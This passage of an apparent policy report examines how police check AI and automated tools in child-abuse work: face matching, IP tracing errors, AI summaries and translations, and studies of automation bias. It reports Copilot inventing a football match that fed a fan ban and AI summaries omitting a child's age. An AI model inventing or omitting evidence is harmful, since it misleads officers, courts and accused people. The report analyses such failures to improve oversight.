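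The commissioner also found that the RCMP had broken Canada's Privacy Act, because Clearview had collected its photographs unlawfully. The RCMP disagreed with that finding but accepted the recommendations on training and on assessing new technology. According to the RCMP's *Response to the Report by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner*, it had already tightened its rules in March 2020, allowing officers to use face recognition only with senior managers' approval and only in urgent cases, to identify victims of child sexual exploitation or when someone's life or safety was in imminent danger. Clearview left Canada in July 2020.

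Ten members of a child-exploitation centre led by the Australian Federal Police signed up for free Clearview trials between November 2019 and January 2020, and seven of them ran searches. OAIC's *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into the Australian Federal Police* (2021), a ruling by the national privacy regulator, found that the force had no logs of these searches and, for many of them, no record of the picture the officer had uploaded. The searches included pictures of victims, possible suspects, an alleged offender, members of the public and police staff. Nobody outside the centre's command knew about the trial, and a police spokesperson reportedly told the media that the force didn't use Clearview.

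The police argued that this was a short, limited trial, partly to test how well the tool handled faces in profile, and that they would have assessed its effects on privacy before buying it. The regulator ruled that they should have assessed those effects before the trial. That seems right, since a search for a real victim or suspect has the same consequences whether or not the police are paying for the software. The regulator ordered the force to hire an independent assessor, correct any weaknesses within ten months and retrain staff who handle personal information.

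Neither regulator found that a Clearview search had led to a wrongful arrest. But without a record of who searched, for whom, and what came back, a supervisor can't check whether an officer chose the right candidate, and a defence lawyer may never learn that there were other candidates.

### From an internet address to a household

Police who want to name the person behind an account usually start with an IP address. An internet provider may assign the same address to different customers at different times, so police must ask who had it at an exact moment. IPCO warned in its report for 2018 that IP address records come in different date formats and time zones. An officer who reads 03/04 as 3 April when the platform meant 4 March will ask about the wrong day, and the provider may correctly name the customer who had the address that day but had nothing to do with the upload.

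IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2024* counted 1,730 reportable errors in requests for communications data, which includes phone records and internet addresses. The errors equalled 0.5% of the number of authorised requests. A wrong identifier, such as a mistyped number, caused 726 of them, and a wrong time or date caused 470. Specialist staff who handle requests to providers made 349 of the time and date errors, so training alone doesn't prevent them. IPCO considers linking an IP address to a home or person the biggest risk of a serious error.

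IPCO and its predecessor, the Interception of Communications Commissioner, have described many such mistakes in child-abuse cases. Most of the examples below are clerical errors, and none is an AI error.

| Source and year | What went wrong | What followed | What a second check could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interception of Communications Commissioner, 2016 | Someone swapped the day and month in a request about a child-blackmail account | Police searched the wrong home and seized devices | The date differed from the original application |
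| Interception of Communications Commissioner, 2016 | A broadband seller had recorded the wrong house number | Police arrested a homeowner at work | The subscriber's name was linked to another house in the street |
| IPCO, 2017 | Staff entered the wrong customer number in one of three lookups in a grooming case | A force received two addresses, one of them wrong | The three results disagreed |
| IPCO, 2019 | Staff selected 2019 instead of 2018 | Police arrested an innocent customer and found the error over four months later | The year differed from the one in the application |
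| IPCO, 2024 | An IP address in a grooming case was incomplete | Officers questioned unconnected people at their home | The provider had attached a warning to the data |

In the wrong house number case, an officer found the mistake by re-examining the data after the homeowner gave a credible denial. The officer could have done the same check before the search. In the 2019 case, police reviewed the evidence only after a forensic examination found nothing incriminating on the customer's devices.

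Repeating a lookup doesn't always catch an error. In another 2019 case, police asked about four IP addresses that a suspect had used to share indecent images, and all four results gave the same customer details. IPCO attributed the error to a misread billing address, which may not be where the customer uses the connection. Results that rely on the same customer record don't independently confirm each other, just as a line-up built around a face match doesn't independently confirm that match.

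Technical faults can also cause errors. In 2019 an overseas social network warned British authorities that a system fault might have put incorrect data in its reports. IPCO found nine reports that might be affected, and the authorities investigated all nine to verify their contents.

Since 2017, a British police strategy has required colleagues to check one another's work at several points when they trace an IP address. IPCO says these checks can greatly reduce or even eliminate the risk of a serious error if staff carry them out diligently. The number of serious errors it found has fallen, which is consistent with that claim. IPCO found 24 in 2017, including 11 cases in which police interviewed or arrested innocent people, according to The Independent. It found two in 2023 and none in 2024.

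The fall is probably smaller than it looks. Phone and internet companies made at least nine of the 24 errors in 2017, and IPCO can now classify an error as serious only if a public authority made it. The error must also have caused significant harm. IPCO judged that the officers who questioned the wrong household about grooming in 2024 hadn't caused enough harm to meet that test.

A colleague can catch a mistyped digit by comparing a request with the original record, but this check can't catch a mistake in the company's own data. That usually takes a second source, such as the name on the OneDrive account in the Manchester case, which came from a different company's records.

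## Checking AI summaries, translations and drafted case documents

Much of what police have to examine on a suspect's phone is text. Chats can show who asked a child for pictures, how old the child claimed to be and whether the two ever met. Software can search these messages, translate them, summarise them and draft documents about them for prosecutors. An officer can check a flagged image by looking at it, but checking a summary requires going back to the messages, which uses up much of the time the software saved.

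### Inventions, omissions and mistranslations

A language model can invent things that aren't in the source. Some inventions are absurd enough for anyone to notice. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) describes an AI-written police report in Utah in which an officer turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the sound of a Disney film. Someone caught the error before anyone submitted the report. A plausible invention, such as a date on which a suspect supposedly met a child, would be much harder to notice, but an officer who looked for the original message would find none.

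Omissions are harder to catch. Suppose police seize a man's phone and find a chat of 1,200 messages with someone he met in an online game. Early on, she writes "im 18". Several hundred messages later, she can't take a call because she has "yr 8 parents eve". Pupils in Year 8 of an English school are 12 or 13. The software's summary leaves out the reference to Year 8: "The two met through a game and became friendly. She told him she was 18. He later asked for photographs, and she sent two."

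Every sentence in that summary is accurate, and an officer who looked up each one would find a message to support it. But a prosecutor who read the summary would probably conclude that both people were adults. The missing message is the best evidence of the girl's age. It also shows that the man had reason to know her age, which matters if he says he believed she was 18.

A random sample of 300 messages would have only a one in four chance of including that message. Reading the whole chat would include it, but takes much longer than reading three sentences. *Quality Matters hits 100th edition* (Forensic Capability Network, 2024) describes a British test in which a model took just over a minute to find three aggressive and emotive phrases in 456 messages, about 21 times faster than an average investigator. At nearly three seconds a message, the investigator would need about an hour to read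 this chat. Searching the original for words such as "yr", "school" and "birthday" would take minutes and would have worked here, but such searches miss children who never use the words searched for.

Mistranslation can hide a child's age too. Spanish speakers use the verb "to have" for ages, so "tengo trece" means "I'm thirteen" but is literally "I have thirteen". Software that translates one message at a time could produce the literal version, and in a conversation about photographs, an English reader would take it to mean thirteen photographs. An officer who doesn't read Spanish could open the original message and still not see the mistake.

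| Mistake | What an officer finds by looking up each statement | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | No message supports the statement | Looking up the statement is enough |
| Omission | Every statement is correct | Searching or reading the original messages |
| Mistranslation | A message the officer may be unable to read | Someone who reads the language |

### DART and TOEX Translate

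British police get several text tools from the Home Office-funded Tackling Organised Exploitation (TOEX) Programme. The main one for messages is the Data Analysis and Review Tool (DART). According to the TOEX Programme's *New TOEX Tool Launched*, an investigator uploads the data extracted from a phone and a list of keywords, or uses one of the tool's ready-made lists for particular types of crime. DART returns keyword counts and lists of items such as phone numbers, bank details, vehicles, social media accounts and locations.

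DART's output is closer to an index than to a written summary. It counts and extracts what is already on the phone, which leaves little room for invented content, so the main risk is missing relevant material. For example, a keyword list containing "13" and "years old" would not find "yr 8".

TOEX Translate translates text from seized phones in bulk and lets officers search it for keywords. If they search only the English version, a translation error can also make them miss a relevant message. For example, a search for "years old" would not find a Spanish-speaking child's age if the software had translated it as "I have thirteen".

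In August 2025 the government announced that every police force in England and Wales would get the TOEX tools, which 13 forces were using at the time. The government's *Police to get cutting edge technology to tackle grooming gangs* put the new funding at £426,000. Officers can use the tools in any criminal investigation, but the expansion supports Operation Beaconport, a national operation led by the National Crime Agency. It includes a review of more than 1,200 closed cases of group-based child sexual exploitation that never reached prosecution, to find any that police or prosecutors wrongly dropped. Keyword searches could help with old cases that contain a lot of text, but reviewers who relied on them alone could miss the same message that the original investigators missed.

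According to the government, the 13 forces had used the tools 12,500 times and saved more than £20 million and 16,000 investigator hours. That is about 77 minutes per use, which is believable. But the money comes to £1,250 for every hour saved, far more than an investigator costs. The total presumably includes other savings, such as commercial software or translators that forces didn't have to pay for, but the announcement has no breakdown. The figures cover the whole set of tools, including one that searches flight records, so they don't show how much time DART or TOEX Translate saved. They also don't show whether officers spent any of the saved hours checking the results.

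### 641,000 messages in 35 minutes

The Metropolitan Police said in April 2026 that a new technology "allows officers to review and risk-assess" 641,000 messages in 35 minutes. That is about 305 messages a second, so the software must be doing nearly all of the reviewing. At the speed in the 2024 test, an investigator would need roughly 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of full-time work, to read them all.

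If the software flagged 1% of the messages, an officer could read those 6,410 in about five hours, and nobody would read the other 634,590. That may still be a great improvement, since few forces could spare an officer for 12 weeks to read one set of messages, and most of the messages might go unread without the software. But officers should treat the unflagged messages as unread, not as harmless. The force didn't name the tool or publish an error rate, so outsiders can't estimate how many of the unflagged messages are dangerous.

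TOEX's descriptions of DART and TOEX Translate don't include accuracy figures either. TOEX Programme (2023) quotes an independent evaluation by the consultancy Crest Advisory, which praised the tools as innovative and time-saving. That evaluation came before DART's launch, and saving time doesn't show that the tools are accurate.

The 2024 test on 456 messages is too small to fill the gap. If there were only three phrases to find, a model that catches 37% of such phrases would still find all three about one time in 20. The project also concerned violence against women and girls, so its results may not apply to grooming messages, which are often friendly rather than aggressive. The researchers suggested using such a tool only to flag items for investigators, not to make decisions.

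*Innovations in natural language processing* describes a much larger trial, in which Korean police researchers used three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5) to analyse more than 140,000 anonymised messages from phones seized in drug investigations. Those models are now well out of date, and success in drug cases wouldn't show that a model can recognise grooming. The most relevant independent result is still the small test by Sanna and colleagues, in which a commercial chat feature missed even explicit messages, though newer language models may do far better.

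### The football match that never took place

The best-documented British case of police missing an AI fabrication concerned football. Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters were banned from their team's November 2025 match against Aston Villa in Birmingham, partly on the advice of West Midlands Police. The advice referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. Microsoft's chatbot Copilot had made it up, according to Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

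Anyone could have discovered this by looking up the fixture. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reports that the police inspectorate blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A parliamentary committee similarly found that the force readily accepted material that supported its assumptions about the fans, according to The Jerusalem Post. The officers believed that Maccabi's supporters were dangerous, so a report of trouble at another match would have seemed unremarkable.

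The force then also misidentified the source of the error. Its chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the mistake came from a Google search and denied that the force had used AI. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*, he did so repeatedly, weeks before admitting in a letter that the error came from Copilot. If the advice had included a source for each claim, he could have checked before answering.

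AI didn't cause all the problems with the advice. The inspectorate found eight inaccuracies, and the force had also greatly exaggerated the trouble at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam. MPs later found that Copilot had contributed to more of the inaccurate evidence than the force had first admitted (Harris, 2026, *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*). People make similar mistakes when they summarise. An August article about the affair in Police Professional wrongly describes the imaginary match as one between Maccabi and Aston Villa.

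Guildford retired in January 2026. The mistake could easily recur in a child-abuse case, because a detective who already believes a suspect is an abuser has the same reason not to question a summary that supports that belief.

### The Derbyshire allegations

In June 2026, Derbyshire Police took an officer off frontline duties and began a criminal investigation for perverting the course of justice. The investigation concerned "the alleged use of AI systems by an officer to create evidential material", according to Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026).

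According to Irish Legal News' *England*, a detective allegedly had a chatbot write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors. He is said to have asked it to make the statements as powerful as possible and to produce material that would support a charge. Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources. The Crown Prosecution Service is reviewing rape convictions but hasn't disclosed how many.

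These are still allegations. The force has since suspended the officer, and the investigation was continuing on 22 October, according to Cedar News' *Derbyshire Police Officer Investigated Over Alleged AI-Generated Evidence in England* (2026). Prosecutors had brought no charges as of late August. No child-abuse case is publicly known to be affected, but the detective also worked on other types of crime that the authorities haven't specified, so child-abuse cases can't be ruled out.

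If the allegations are true, asking the officer to check the chatbot's output would have achieved nothing, because he wanted it slanted. Someone else would have had to compare the documents with what the victims had told police.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious police misconduct in England and Wales, is looking into a senior Derbyshire detective's use of Copilot between May 2025 and June 2026. Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records* describes this as a separate case involving a different officer. The detective allegedly used Copilot to assess risks and to justify decisions in criminal investigations. The IOPC has made no finding. Defence lawyers can examine a senior investigator's decision records for flaws at trial. If a chatbot wrote the reasons, the records may not show why the detective made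 those decisions.

TechSpot reports that Derbyshire approved Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, but barred officers from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. That rule is hard to follow because an officer can't get a useful summary of a case without entering information about it. A force that wants officers to use AI for case documents needs to give them a tool approved for case data.

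A week before the Derbyshire investigation became public, Alex Murray, head of the national centre PoliceAI, said that several forces had been told to stop drafting court statements and other materials with AI because of doubts about its reliability. Irish Legal News instead describes this as a request to pause while PoliceAI develops safeguards. Murray wasn't aware of any prosecution that had collapsed because of AI misuse. PoliceAI is developing its own AI tools to prepare and check case files.

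### Making each statement traceable

Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer, argues in Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) that someone must check important AI-written material against the original evidence, even though checking uses up some of the time AI saves. Finding a draft reasonable isn't enough, and asking the chatbot how it reached its answer isn't reliable, because it may make up the explanation too.

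Checking is much faster if every factual statement links to the message, page or minute of recording it came from. For a case summary with 40 factual statements, an officer who takes two minutes to check each one needs 80 minutes, but doesn't have to search the whole phone for each source. The officer must open the links, because a model can attach a real link to a claim that the source doesn't support. The West Midlands claim would have failed this check at once, because there was no genuine record of the match to link to.

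Links are especially important for what a child has told police. The Metropolitan Police says that children's recorded interviews inform charging decisions and that juries often watch them. If a child says "I think it was after school" and the summary omits "I think", a prosecutor will think the child was more certain than they were. A link to that minute of the recording would let the prosecutor hear exactly what the child said.

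Officers can't find omissions by following links, so they also need a short list of questions to answer from the original messages. In a grooming case, these should cover the child's age, what the suspect knew about it, whether the two met and whether anything points to an innocent explanation. Officers should preferably answer these questions before reading the AI summary, so that it doesn't influence what they look for.

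TOEX already uses a similar order for a tool called the Intelligence Classification Engine. Staff first read intelligence reports and flag possible child sexual exploitation themselves. The software then looks for cases they missed, according to TOEX Programme's *TOEX Intelligence Classification Engine (ICE) Tool Launch*. Used this way, the software can only add to what people have found, provided they read as carefully as they would without it. Having people read first saves less time than having the software go first and would be impossible for 641,000 messages, but it is practical for the few conversations on which a charge depends.

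### Translation before charge

A machine translation is good enough for many leads. If a message seems to reveal where a child is being held, police should act on it without waiting for a translator. But before prosecutors charge someone based on a translated conversation, a qualified translator should work from the original text and certify the result. An officer who reads only English can't do this check.

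Certified translation of everything on a phone would be very expensive, so the translator could cover only the messages that the prosecution relies on and enough of the surrounding conversation to show what they mean. In the Spanish example, the question before "tengo trece" would probably show whether the child was giving an age or counting photographs. The translator should also be able to search the rest of the chat in the original language, because the machine may have mistranslated a message that would help either side. If police must decide on a charge within hours, they can have the most important messages translated first.

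### Keeping drafts and telling the defence

Forces also need to keep a record of how they used the software. According to a TOEX Programme leaflet, the TOEX tools don't store data, and users save the results to their own force's account. This limits the damage if someone breaks into the shared system. But an officer who saves only the final version may leave no record of what the software first produced. The force should keep the source material, the officer's instructions, the name and version of the tool, its first draft and the officer's changes. In a case like the one alleged in Derbyshire, the instructions would matter most, because they would show whether the officer had asked for an accurate summary or a persuasive one.

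Thorne lists questions a defence lawyer may ask about AI-written material, including what information the tool received, what it produced and whether anyone checked every claim. Lawyers can ask these questions only if they know that police used AI. Prosecutors in England and Wales must already disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. A first draft more favourable to the suspect than the final version would probably qualify. But this rule depends on someone recognising that the draft matters, so it would be safer to tell the defence about any use of AI in documents the prosecution relies on.

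Disclosing every prompt in full could expose victims' private details and overload both sides with paperwork. In most cases, a short note naming the tool, what officers used it for and who checked the result would be enough, with the full record available if the defence disputes anything. In Derbyshire, the CPS is having to contact defence teams about cases that have already ended in convictions.

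The defence also needs the original messages, because an omission can hurt either side. If the software had kept the girl's message about Year 8 and left out "im 18", the prosecutor might have charged the man without knowing that she had lied about her age. His lawyer could find that message only in the full chat.

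## How often reviewers catch the machine's mistakes

Most of the evidence on how well people catch software's mistakes comes from hospitals, laboratory tests of face matching and a child-welfare hotline, rather than from policing. None of the experiments described here tested officers on real CSAM flags, but they show which conditions make reviewers more likely to miss an error. Police could measure how often their own staff miss errors.

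### What oversight policies assume

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty of them restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that officials must be free to depart from its output, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. The EU's older rule for police uses the "solely" wording, and British law now combines it with "meaningful".

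Green objects that all these policies assume people can tell when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. The research suggests they often can't. They follow bad advice, and when they override the software, they often override good advice. A ban on solely automated decisions is also easy to satisfy, since an agency only needs someone to sign off. Green thinks such policies can do harm, because a faulty tool looks acceptable once a person is formally in charge of it, and that person then takes the blame for its errors.

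Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have a say in whether to approve it. For a police force, this would mean testing whether reviewers catch a classifier's mistakes before relying on them to do so.

One objection is that much of the research tested the wrong people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four that didn't used experts doing tasks from their own field. A detective who may have to defend a search in court has much more reason to be careful than an online worker guessing whether a stranger will reoffend.

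Another reply is that poor review can still be better than none. In the earlier example of a company scanning uploads, where 91% of flags are wrong, a reviewer who catches only half of the wrong ones still keeps thousands of innocent people from being reported to the police. That is a good reason to keep the reviewer, but it doesn't answer Green's main point that the agency might never have adopted the tool if it had known how weak the review would be.

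### Professionals who followed wrong advice

Experts doing familiar work can still follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

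No patient's treatment depended on those ratings, so the radiologists may have been less careful than usual. But the task was very close to their normal job, and experience reduced the damage without eliminating it.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied what happens when a tool gets worse while people are using it. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but its actual accuracy fell over four rounds from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero. The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

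Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a popular safeguard that didn't work here. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same throughout, but many abandoned correct answers when the AI disagreed. As the AI got worse, physicians lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. In the last round, those who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

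The experiment was small and the AI's collapse was unusually fast. But it is a warning for police forces that want officers to answer key questions about a chat before reading the AI summary, because an officer can still change a correct answer after reading it. The force should keep the first answer on record so that a supervisor can see what changed and ask why.

Warning people about AI errors helps a little. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify fictitious tissue samples with an AI that made systematic mistakes. In the first of three experiments, with 175 students, those who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed its bad advice less than those who read that it was right 80% of the time. But in the third experiment, people with the AI's help made more errors than people working alone, even after a warning. The EU's requirement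 that overseers stay aware of automation bias is therefore sensible, but awareness alone won't prevent the bias.

Explaining the software's reasoning may not help either. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested several kinds of explanation for a crime-hotspot prediction tool on 12 policing experts and 180 lay people. None of the explanations led people to trust the tool when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong.

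The design of the software also affects how often reviewers correct mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort. If a grading program lets an officer accept a category with one key but requires several clicks and a written reason to change it, the officer will probably leave more wrong grades uncorrected.

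Some studies find much smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias rates of 9.0% and 3.9% in its two samples. It counted only people who switched from their own answer to the software's wrong one, so it couldn't measure how often people overlook something because the software hasn't flagged it. An officer would miss an illegal file in this way if a classifier had scored it as harmless.

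### Examiners who see the face match first

In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018), people compared pairs of faces shown with an on-screen label such as "same" or "different". Across three experiments, they were less accurate when the label was wrong.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested 129 lay people in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Each participant saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, decided whether each pair showed the same person, and then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system that was right 92% of the time. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and 79% of the time with the system's help.

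Participants did better with the software than without it, but worse than the software would have done alone. They rejected many of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones. In the 774 decisions where the software was wrong, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 138 times. They did so 33% of the time when their first answer was a guess, but only 7% of the time when they felt sure of it.

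This finding raises doubts about any policy that relies on an officer taking a second look at two faces. However, the participants had no special training and couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the system's answer. Trained facial examiners do better than lay people. An officer can also look for other evidence, which is likely to improve the decision more than looking at the same photographs again.

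Hua and colleagues found that participants relied on the system more when they had only two seconds to look. They expected participants to accept more of the system's errors under time pressure, but couldn't confirm this. The system made only two errors at each speed, which may have been too few to detect a real difference.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) ran an experiment closer to a police search. They showed 149 lay people a photograph of a robber beside three candidates, all of them presumably innocent. In one task, each candidate had a randomly assigned confidence score of 98, 90 or 84. People rated the candidate with the highest score as looking most like the robber, but were no more likely to identify him as the robber.

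In another task, the researchers assigned descriptions to the candidates at random, presenting one as having committed similar crimes, one as having been in prison at the time and one as a military veteran. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51% picked the man said to have committed similar crimes, about twice as many as picked either of the others. The finding is relevant to the case of Willie Lynch, in which a Jacksonville analyst sent officers his criminal history along with his photograph.

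Most participants in the experiment failed an attention check, and the two tasks' results are hard to compare because the faces were white in one and Black in the other. Still, in the task with confidence scores, 74% of participants identified an innocent man as the robber, although they could have answered "none of them".

Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and criminal records from examiners, at least until they have recorded a decision. But the British investigators who spoke to Nowack and colleagues wanted to see confidence scores, which they thought would help them judge how far to trust a result. Both views are reasonable. A supervisor could use the scores to decide which candidates need checking, without showing the scores to the person who compares the faces.

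### When errors are rare

When software makes fewer errors, reviewers can become more likely to miss those that remain. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people checked whether two photographs showed the same person. They missed 25% of the mismatches when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only 10% were.

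Suppose officers check 1,000 matches from a program that is wrong half of the time, and they miss 125 of its 500 errors. Suppose a new version is wrong only 10% of the time, and they miss 50 of its 100 errors in the same number of matches. The new version is clearly better, but the number of errors that get past the officers falls by only 60%, while the total number of errors falls by 80%.

The strength of this effect is uncertain. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two other studies that found no significant difference when mismatches were rare. If the effect is real, it matters most for the most accurate tools. Google's reviewers rejected only about one in 180 hash matches in 2024, so a reviewer there could see many correct matches before a wrong one.

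### The call screeners in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff choose which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used official records to rate each family's risk from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases carried a "mandatory" label, and staff could decline to investigate them only with a supervisor's approval.

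The county later discovered that a technical fault had corrupted some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study how staff responded to wrong scores. They analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction and calculated what the scores should have been.

Staff often did not follow incorrect scores. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, compared with 57% of those given the label by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. These choices seem to have been good, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated in that range led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

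The study doesn't show that staff noticed the fault. They may have acted on something worrying they heard on the phone or saw in the family's records, whatever the score was. The result for the child is the same, but the staff's success would then have depended on having other information.

De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for the result. Staff had the access and time to check the original call and the county's records, which often still held the correct facts. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool showed only a number, without an explanation that might have discouraged them from looking further.

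Police may lack some of these advantages. A tip may give a detective only a label and an IP address, and some American courts require a warrant to open the file. An officer grading 2,000 images an hour has no time to consult anything else. New officers may never have graded images without software, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether staff hired after the tool's introduction would do as well.

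The study also excluded reports of sexual abuse or bodily injury, the calls most like police cases, because existing rules required staff to investigate them. Even these well-placed staff investigated more than half of the cases wrongly labeled mandatory, although some of those may have deserved investigation for other reasons.

Police checking a flagged picture have an easier task than hotline staff, who had to predict what would happen to a child, because an officer can often see at once that the picture is a holiday photograph. The Allegheny result is therefore most relevant to decisions that depend on facts outside the file, such as whether to search a home. It supports giving the detective the full tip, the account records and enough time to read them.

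### What a 99% catch rate leaves

Even an excellent reviewer passes many errors if the software makes enough of them. In the earlier example, a classifier that scans a million uploads raises 9,990 false flags and 950 correct ones. A reviewer who catches 99% of the false flags still passes about 100. The table shows how quickly that number grows as the reviewer catches a smaller share, assuming the reviewer correctly passes all 950 illegal files.

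| False flags the reviewer catches | False flags that get through | Innocent share of the files passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 100 | about 10% |
| 90% | 999 | about 51% |
| 70% | 2,997 | about 76% |
| 50% | 4,995 | about 84% |

A reviewer who catches nine in ten false flags would be doing well by the standard of most of these experiments, but half of the files passed to police would still be innocent. On the seized device in the same example, the classifier raises only 80 false flags, so that reviewer would pass eight innocent files, which is 0.4% of all the files passed. A force therefore can't set one acceptable catch rate for every task.

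Adding a second reviewer can help a great deal. If *F* is the number of false flags, *m*₁ the share that the first reviewer misses and *m*₂ the share of those misses that the second reviewer also misses, then

$$\text{false flags that get through} = F \times m_1 \times m_2$$

If the second reviewer works independently and also misses 1%, only about one of the 9,990 false flags gets through. If the second reviewer instead sees the first one's decision and, out of trust, accepts half of the mistakes, about 50 get through.

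That second assumption is only an illustration, but earlier decisions do influence people's judgments. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers judged how similar pairs of faces were after seeing an earlier decision about them. The earlier decision swayed the volunteers equally whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. An officer who is told that a colleague confirmed a match may therefore judge it no more independently than one who is told that the software did.

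Two reviewers can make the same mistakes even when the second can't see the first's decision, because some pictures are hard for everyone. Suppose that 120 of the 9,990 false flags are so ambiguous that any reviewer has an even chance of passing them. The first reviewer passes 60 of these and 40 of the easier ones, which is still a 99% catch rate overall. A blind second reviewer then passes about 30 of the 60 and almost none of the 40. About 30 false flags therefore get past both reviewers, compared with 100 after the first review alone and about one if the reviewers' mistakes were fully independent. Only more information, such as the age of the person in the picture, would settle most of those 30.

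A second reviewer can also increase the number of illegal files that are wrongly rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the 950 illegal files, one reviewer rejects 19, and two reject about 38 between them if either can reject a file alone. Sending disagreements to a third person is safer than always siding with the stricter or the more lenient reviewer.

### How a force could measure its reviewers

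The most direct test is to plant items with known answers among the real ones. A supervisor could attach a CSAM label to a legal picture of a young-looking adult, or put a wrong category on an image that several officers have already graded, and see whether the reviewer corrects it. Testing for false flags requires only legal pictures, so it needn't expose officers to more abuse. For face searches, Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people who cannot be guilty, such as lookalikes who died before the crime. If an examiner picks one, the force knows the examiner has made a mistake.

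Such tests need a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer misses 10 out of 200, the best estimate of the miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. To show a miss rate below about 1%, a reviewer would have to catch 300 out of 300. If one image in 50 is a planted error, the reviewer would have to check 15,000 images to see 300 of them, which would take 75 hours at the manual rate of 200 an hour. A force could more easily pool the results of a whole team.

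The force must remove every planted item before it reaches a case file. Officers will know that some images are tests and may take more care as a result, but that does no harm if the tests never stop. Planted items also make errors more common, which might keep reviewers alert. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* recommends testing whether people still detect failures after repeated exposure to a tool. One test at the end of training wouldn't show that, since the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study came to trust the tool after only ten correct suggestions.

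Blind second review gives an estimate from real cases. Suppose that two officers separately check all 1,980 flagged files on the example device. One rejects 72, the other rejects 70, and 63 files are on both lists. If all these rejections are right and the officers' mistakes are independent, the estimated number of false flags is

$$\frac{72 \times 70}{63} = 80$$

The two officers found 79 false flags between them, so they probably missed about one. The first officer caught 90% of the false flags and the second about 88%. If both officers tend to misjudge the same pictures, the formula will underestimate the total number of false flags, so it works best alongside planted items.

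Override rates, the share of the software's results that reviewers change, are easier to collect but easier to misread. About 4% of the flags on the example device are wrong. If an officer overrides 1% of the flags, they have missed at least three-quarters of the false ones. If they override 4%, they may have caught every false flag, or they may have rejected 80 genuine images of abuse. An override rate close to zero should prompt a closer look, but it could mean that the software is very accurate.

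The time an officer spends on each item can show that they went too fast to review it, but not that they reviewed it well. A program can record that an officer closed a 40-second video after two seconds, or confirmed 500 grades in a minute. But an officer who spends 20 seconds on every image may still agree with whatever the software suggests. If a force sets a minimum time, some officers will just wait before confirming the grade.

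The force should also record what happened after each decision: whether the account's owner turned out to be someone else, whether a search found anything, or whether a court rejected a grade. Without this record, reviewers may never learn that they were wrong, and Stewart and Kukucka point out that experience improves accuracy only with such feedback. The record will mostly cover accepted flags, because police investigate those and usually learn nothing more about the rejected ones, so someone should also recheck a random sample of rejected flags. An arrest shouldn't count as proof that the flag was right, since several of the wrongful arrests described earlier began with a false match.

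### Testing compliance with the EU rules

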